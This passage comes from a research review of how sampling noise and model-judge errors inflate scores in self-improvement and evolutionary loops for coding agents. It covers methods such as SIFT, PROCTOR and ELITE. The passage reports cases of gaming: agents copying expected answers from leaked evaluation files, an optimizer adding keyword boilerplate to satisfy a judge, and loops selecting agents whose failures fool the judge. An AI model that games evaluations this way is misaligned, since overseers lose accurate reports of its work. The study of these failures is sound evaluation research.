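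Shawn proposed another rule, PACE, in 2026 to control the risk of accepting a false improvement. According to Hu and Tang, it works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of money and bets half of its money on the candidate for each item where the candidate and the current version get different results. A win for the candidate multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate if the money reaches 20 units.

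That takes at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with 16 items. The published rule raised accuracy by only 0.02 points per decision with 16 items and by 0.43 points with 128. Hu and Tang tested it only on single decisions, so its effect over whole runs is unknown. Its error guarantee also applies only to one fixed candidate tested on new items, so it doesn't cover a loop that picks the best of several candidates and reuses the items.

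Another approach leaves the search loop unchanged and corrects the score it reports. SIREN, by Xu and colleagues (2026), estimates how much a search that reuses benchmark items has inflated the score. According to Hu and Tang, SIREN uses held-out data to quantify uncertainty about the whole procedure's performance and assumes, among other things, that the shortlist of candidates is fixed.

Hu and Tang recommend a simple audit in which the evaluator scores the starting and final versions on 64 items that the loop has never used. In their runs with 16 selection items, the audit removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. It required about a tenth more evaluations. The remaining error is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs, so measuring a small improvement would take several hundred items.

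### Adding the judge's errors

In all of these experiments, a script compared the model's output with a known answer. The noise came from small samples of tasks, and the researchers did not test agents or code. A judge adds its own errors, which Hu and Tang did not model. The formula for the judged rate can extend their model to include these errors, but the extension is a calculation, not an experimental result.

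Each candidate's judged score is

score = FPR + J × true rate + candidate-specific bias + sampling noise

FPR and J are the judge's typical values for this group of candidates. The bias is how much the judge favours or penalises a particular candidate, like the differential component in comparisons between two agents. As in those comparisons, the FPR cancels out, and adding tasks reduces the sampling noise but not the bias.

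If the biases have a standard deviation of b and are unrelated to the true rates, the winner's true lead over the average candidate is

κ × J × s² / √(J² × s² + b² + e²)

The next table uses the earlier example of four candidates, with s = 3 points and v = 0.05. The judge's J is 0.38, the median for GPT-6 Sol, and b is 3 points.

| Tasks | True lead with exact grading | True lead with the judge | Winner's lead in the judged scores |
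|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 6.6 points |
| 256 | 2.8 points | 1.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Unlimited | 3.1 points | 1.1 points | 3.3 points |

Even with unlimited tasks, picking candidates by the judge's scores would give a worse result on average than exact grading with 16 tasks, and about the same result as exact grading with eight. The winner leads by 3.3 points in the judged scores, of which 2.9 come from the judge's bias and 0.4 from the winner's better work.

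A low J would do much less harm without candidate-specific bias. The judge would then need about seven times as many tasks (1/J²) to select candidates as well as exact grading does, and with unlimited tasks its selections would recover the full 3.1-point lead.

The result depends heavily on b, and the 3-point value is an assumption. Li measured differential error between separate versions of coding agents, and a judge may treat candidates more equally when they differ by only a few lines of instructions. If b were 1 point, the true lead with unlimited tasks would be 2.3 points. The bias may also be related to quality. A judge that favours stronger candidates would pick the better one more often but would still exaggerate the gain.

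Stricter acceptance rules don't solve this problem. With enough tasks, a candidate that the judge favours will pass any significance test based on the judge's verdicts. A held-out audit graded by the same judge has the same weakness. New tasks remove the effect of the winner's luck on the old ones, but the judge may still favour the winner, so the audit needs reference labels.

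## Model judges inside evolutionary and self-improvement loops

An evolutionary loop selects a candidate many times over, and each winner becomes the starting point for new candidates. For agents, the language model usually stays the same while another model, or a second copy of it, rewrites the scaffold. A typical loop has five steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Propose a change to the parent's code or instructions, which creates a new candidate.
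3. Score the candidate.
4. Decide whether to keep it in the archive.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then report a final score for the best agent.

A judge in this loop can rank candidates, which affects which ones become parents or get a full test. It can also accept or reject changes, or supply the final score. Later test runs can correct a bad ranking, although the loop will have spent effort on weak candidates. Nothing later in the loop corrects a wrong final score.

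The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a 2025 system in which a coding agent edits its own code, uses test runs in all three places. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes how the DGM works on Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 programming tasks in six languages. Each new agent first attempts 10 tasks to filter out broken versions, and the remaining agents then attempt 50. The DGM keeps the full benchmark for the final score. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery, also scores its candidate programs by running them.

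The main reason to use a judge is that running every candidate is expensive. Fu and colleagues cite a cost of more than $22,000 for a search on SWE-bench.

### How a judge's error becomes a selection pressure

Suppose a loop uses a judge's scores to choose which of two agents becomes the next parent. Agent A solves 50% of its tasks and agent B solves 46%. The judge accepts 80% of correct patches from either agent. But B's incorrect patches look more convincing, so the judge accepts 55% of them, compared with 40% of A's.

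| Per 100 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 50 | 46 |
| Correct patches that the judge accepts | 40 | 36.8 |
| Incorrect patches that the judge accepts | 20 | 29.7 |
| Judged rate | 60% | 66.5% |

B is 4 points worse than A, but the judge scores it 6.5 points higher, so B becomes the parent. The two would have tied if the judge had accepted only 43% of B's failures.

In a loop, that choice also harms later generations, because B's descendants inherit its code, including whatever makes its failures convincing. A lucky test result isn't part of the code, so they don't inherit it.

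The judge's errors also determine which changes raise an agent's score. If a change to agent A raised the judge's FPR on A's failures from 40% to 55% without helping A solve any more tasks, A's judged rate would rise by 7.5 points. At the original FPR, A would have to solve about 19 more tasks out of 100 to gain as much. An agent that solved nothing would score 90% if the judge accepted 90% of its failures, which is more than the 80% a perfect agent scores with this judge.

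Real judging errors may have the opposite effect. Li found that coding judges accept more failed patches from stronger agents. This bias would often help the better candidate win. But a loop tries many changes, so it has many chances to find one that the judge overrates.

### Using a judge to decide what to test

Fu and colleagues introduced SIFT in September 2026 as a cheaper version of the DGM's search. Its judge compares each new agent with up to ten of the strongest existing ones, one pair at a time. It reads the source files that differ between the two agents and predicts which agent will perform better. It is not given the benchmark tasks or the results.

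A Bradley-Terry model then turns these wins and losses into a single ranking. It gives each agent a strength, θ, and assumes that

P(agent i beats agent j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

An agent with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. SIFT chooses the strengths that best fit all the verdicts. It also adds a few imaginary wins and losses to every pair, so an agent with few comparisons doesn't get an extreme strength.

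To choose a parent, SIFT draws an agent at random, with probability proportional to

e^−(judge rank + test rank) / (1 + times already chosen)

The best agent has rank 0, and one place in the judge's ranking counts as much as one place in the test ranking. An agent that tops both rankings is about seven times as likely to be chosen as the parent as one that comes second in both, until the loop has used it several times. A new agent is given its parent's test rank until its own results are available, so the judge can make it a parent before its tests are finished.

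The same two ranks determine the order of testing. Each new agent must first get through four easy tasks, then waits for a run on 50 tasks. The judge decides which agents go first but doesn't bar any from testing. Fu and colleagues suggest a strict cutoff as future work.

The table shows final scores on all 225 Polyglot tasks for two coding models. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a method related to the DGM, chooses parents partly by how well their descendants perform.

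| Search | Judge | Qwen3-Coder-30B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | none | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| DGM | none | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| HGM | none | 30.5% | not given |
| SIFT | none | not given | 29.8% |
| SIFT | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 31.1% | not given |
| SIFT | GPT-5 mini | not given | 31.6% |
| SIFT | GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 35.1% |

The best evidence that the judge helped comes from o3-mini, because SIFT also ran without a judge on that model. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the score rose from 29.8% to 35.1%, or 12 more tasks. Three repeats of the o3-mini experiment scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The gain with GPT-5 mini was about four tasks, and SIFT's lead over HGM with the Qwen judge was one or two tasks, so either difference could be due to chance.

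Ten comparisons by GPT-5.4 cost $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 tasks with o3-mini costs $6.00. The whole Qwen search cost $34.30, including $4.10 for the judge. It took 224 hours of processor time, about a tenth of the DGM's and less than HGM's 347, but most of the speedup came from writing and testing agents in parallel rather than from the judge. The cost of the o3-mini search is unclear because the paper gives $150 for 30 steps in one place and $86.80 for 20 steps in another.

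In the best runs, the judge was a stronger model than the one that solved the tasks. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't purely self-judged improvement. For the newest agents, there may be no stronger model to judge them.

The judge's agreement with test results also depends on what it reads. On 50 agents from the Qwen search, its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with those results when it read complete source files, but only 0.40 when it read the chain of changes that had produced each agent.

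A judge can sometimes correct a misleading test score. Fu and colleagues ran SIFT with and without a judge on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Agents attempted 50 of these tasks during the search, and the researchers then tested selected agents three times on all 89.

| Agent | Score during the search | Average on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 (28%) | 29.2% |
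| Judge's top choice | 18 of 50 (36%) | 36.7% |
| Highest test score, search with judge | 19 of 50 (38%) | 28.1% |
| Highest test score, search without judge | 19 of 50 (38%) | 29.2% |

In both searches, the agent with the highest test score turned out to be no better than the starting agent, an example of the winner's curse. In the judge's search, the judge ranked another agent higher after reading the code. It identified that the top-scoring agent's main new feature, a step that checked solutions, was switched off by default. These results come from a single search of each kind, but they show that a judge's errors can be less harmful than the noise in a small test set.

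### Replacing the judge during the search

If the judge never changes, the loop can keep exploiting the same errors. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the judge evolve too. Their loop improves a coding agent and a code reviewer together, and uses both test results and the reviewer's verdicts to guide the search.

At set points, a new reviewer replaces the current one if it does better on a fixed set of patches with known accept or reject decisions. Later reviewers also earn credit for rejecting patches that the old reviewer had accepted. This should discourage leniency, but it could make reviewers too strict if some of those patches were correct.

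On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best agent from the search with model reviewers passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search that used only the tests. The two searches did about equally well at equal cost. The difference appeared later, when the tests-only search stopped finding better agents. However, Iacob and colleagues report that only the top reviewer rejected most failing patches.

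When a new reviewer took over, the search deleted every score that depended on the old one. The ranking of the agents then changed and never returned to its earlier order, even as new scores accumulated. In a control run that kept the old scores, the rankings before and after a change of reviewer correlated at 0.90 or higher. The choice of judge can therefore change which agents a search favours, but the new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate.

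Changing the judge also makes scores hard to compare over time. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a higher score after the change can reflect changes in both the agent and the criterion. Held-out tests avoid this problem because they stay the same throughout.

### Loops that improved the score and not the agent

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report on several months of running loops that automatically rewrite a model's instructions. It lists eleven ways the evaluation went wrong.

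In one loop, a judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for every missing rating. The constant 3s had an average error of 0.92 points against the reference scores, compared with 0.96 for the original ratings, so the loop promoted the broken instructions.

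In another example, agents appeared to pass all 47 cases in a contract-analysis suite, but they had copied the expected answers from files they found from earlier evaluations. The copying was exposed by a faulty test case that required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. Without those files or any tools, agents with the same instructions passed only 68.1% of cases. Removing the tools may also have made the work harder, so copying may not explain the entire gap.

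A data-processing error caused more lasting damage by labeling a contract compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the answer wrong. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse.

These three failures came from a parser, leaked answers and a bad label, so a more accurate judge would not have prevented them. The judge did cause another failure by giving too much credit for certain keywords when it compared an agent's explanations with reference explanations. The optimizer made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding violations.

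Wahi's response was PROCTOR, a loop in which fixed rules can overrule the judge. A proposed change goes through several stages:

1. A script limits the number of edits and examples, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output format hasn't changed.
2. A judge, called the Teacher, reads the change and decides whether it is sound and general enough.
3. The system applies the change, reruns the training cases and reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

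The Teacher can't approve a change that the script rejects. The agents also run in an environment without stored answers, and the larger suites have held-out cases. Some suites contain a deliberately impossible case, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Over about 50 iterations, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had the Teacher's approval but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. A judge that only reads a change can therefore miss serious harm that becomes obvious when the agent runs.

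The count of 13 is weaker evidence for the safeguards as a whole. It includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. Wahi also didn't compare the loop with one that lacked the safeguards. In the two contract suites with free-form answers, a judge decides whether each case passes, so rerunning the cases wouldn't catch a change that exploits that judge's errors.

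The findings may not carry over to coding agents. Nine of the ten suites consisted of legal and commercial documents, and the tenth tested a judge of code quality, not an agent that writes code. Only 15 of the tenth suite's 54 reference labels came from people, and a model tuned to match those 15 supplied the other 39.

Those labels also limit what the report can show about improving a judge. Four rounds of rubric changes produced no clear gain. Asking the judge for its reasoning before the score then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This means the judge matched the labels on five more codebases out of 54, and those labels were mostly another model's ratings.

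### Self-improvement without testing candidates

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed benchmark runs from the loop altogether. Their method, ELITE, dates from November 2026 and works as follows in each generation:

1. A model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements.
2. It implements each one separately, always starting from the same parent.
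3. Scripts discard versions that don't compile, don't load or change files they shouldn't.
4. The model reads the remaining versions, decides which of their features work well together, and writes one new agent that combines them.
5. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes stricter checks, including a short trial of its tools.

A model still selects which features to keep and can misjudge them, but the loop doesn't produce a score that a candidate could inflate.

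Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all three. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (subset) | Polyglot (subset) | Test runs during search | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | none | none |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 16 |
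| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 5 |

The DGM and HGM guided their searches with results from the same SWE-bench Pro tasks used to score them, so their scores on that benchmark are probably too high. On the other two benchmarks, which none of the searches used, neither method beat the starting agent by more than about a point. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again came last of the three methods on SWE-bench Pro and first on the other two benchmarks.

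The researchers also kept the step that produces seven candidates but selected one of them instead of combining their features.

| How the loop produces the next agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine features (ELITE) | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Pick the best on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Pick by pairwise judging, as in SIFT | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
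| Let a model pick one | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Combine features without the scripted checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The three versions that pick a single candidate had only one run each, so small differences between them mean little. Pairwise judging did well on two benchmarks but scored 18 points below the starting agent on Polyglot. Unlike SIFT, this version had no test results to balance the judge's choices. Removing the scripted checks hurt performance the most and eliminated all of ELITE's gains.

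Choosing the best candidate may have mattered less here because most candidates worked. In one run, the starting agent scored 60% on SWE-bench Pro. Of the seven candidates for the first accepted update, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. Two later updates in the same run lowered the score, and ELITE could not detect this because it never tests its candidates. Skipping tests would be much riskier in Hu and Tang's loops, where most rewrites were harmful.

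### Whether judge errors change which agent wins

A literature search found no study that directly measured how often judge errors change which coding or security agent an evolutionary run selects, although one may exist. The closest evidence for coding comes from Fu and colleagues, who repeated the Terminal-Bench search with GPT-5, a weaker judge than GPT-5.4.

The two judges' rankings had almost the same correlation with full test results (0.71 for GPT-5 and 0.72 for GPT-5.4, each across 20 agents), but GPT-5.4 ordered its top five agents more accurately. It put all ten pairs in the right order, while GPT-5 got only half of the pairs in its own top five right. GPT-5's top choice also wasn't the best agent in its archive. The best agent from the GPT-5 search scored 34.5%, compared with 36.7% for the GPT-5.4 search. With only one search per judge, chance could explain that difference.

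GPT-5.4 may also have made a consistent error. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent it ranked first averaged 50.4% over four runs, while the agent it ranked second averaged 53.8%. Fu and colleagues observed that the judge tended to favour cautious changes over added machinery. But the gap is only about two tasks, and each agent's score varied by about that much between runs.

*JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) provides a direct measurement for web-shopping agents. The researchers evolved programs that buy products in WebShop, a simulated online store. The loop received only a judge's scores and comments, and the researchers checked the true rewards afterwards. One judge used a fixed rubric, and the other was a program they had evolved on shopping tasks with known rewards.

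On candidates from the fixed-rubric searches, the fixed-rubric judge failed to pick the best program so far in an average of 17 of the 40 rounds, while the evolved judge picked it in every round. The fixed-rubric judge's mistakes lowered the reward of its final choice by an average of only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its searches ended with an average reward of 0.697, compared with 0.780 for the evolved judge's searches.

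A perfect final choice would have closed only about a tenth of that gap. Most of the gap arose because the two judges led the loop to write different programs. Each judge's scores and comments went back to the model that proposed the next changes, so an error could affect later proposals as well as the choice of candidate. In one example, an agent bought a rug of the right kind, colour and price but the wrong size, for a true reward of 0.83. The fixed-rubric judge gave it 0.32 and also marked the price as wrong, although it was within the limit. The evolved judge gave it 0.83 and marked only the size as wrong.

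Researchers could run the same experiment with coding agents. They could save every candidate from a judge-guided search, run the tests on all of them afterwards, and check whether the test results would have led to the same parent the judge chose in each round. They would also need to repeat whole searches using the tests instead of the judge, because the saved candidates don't include agents that the search would have produced from different parents.
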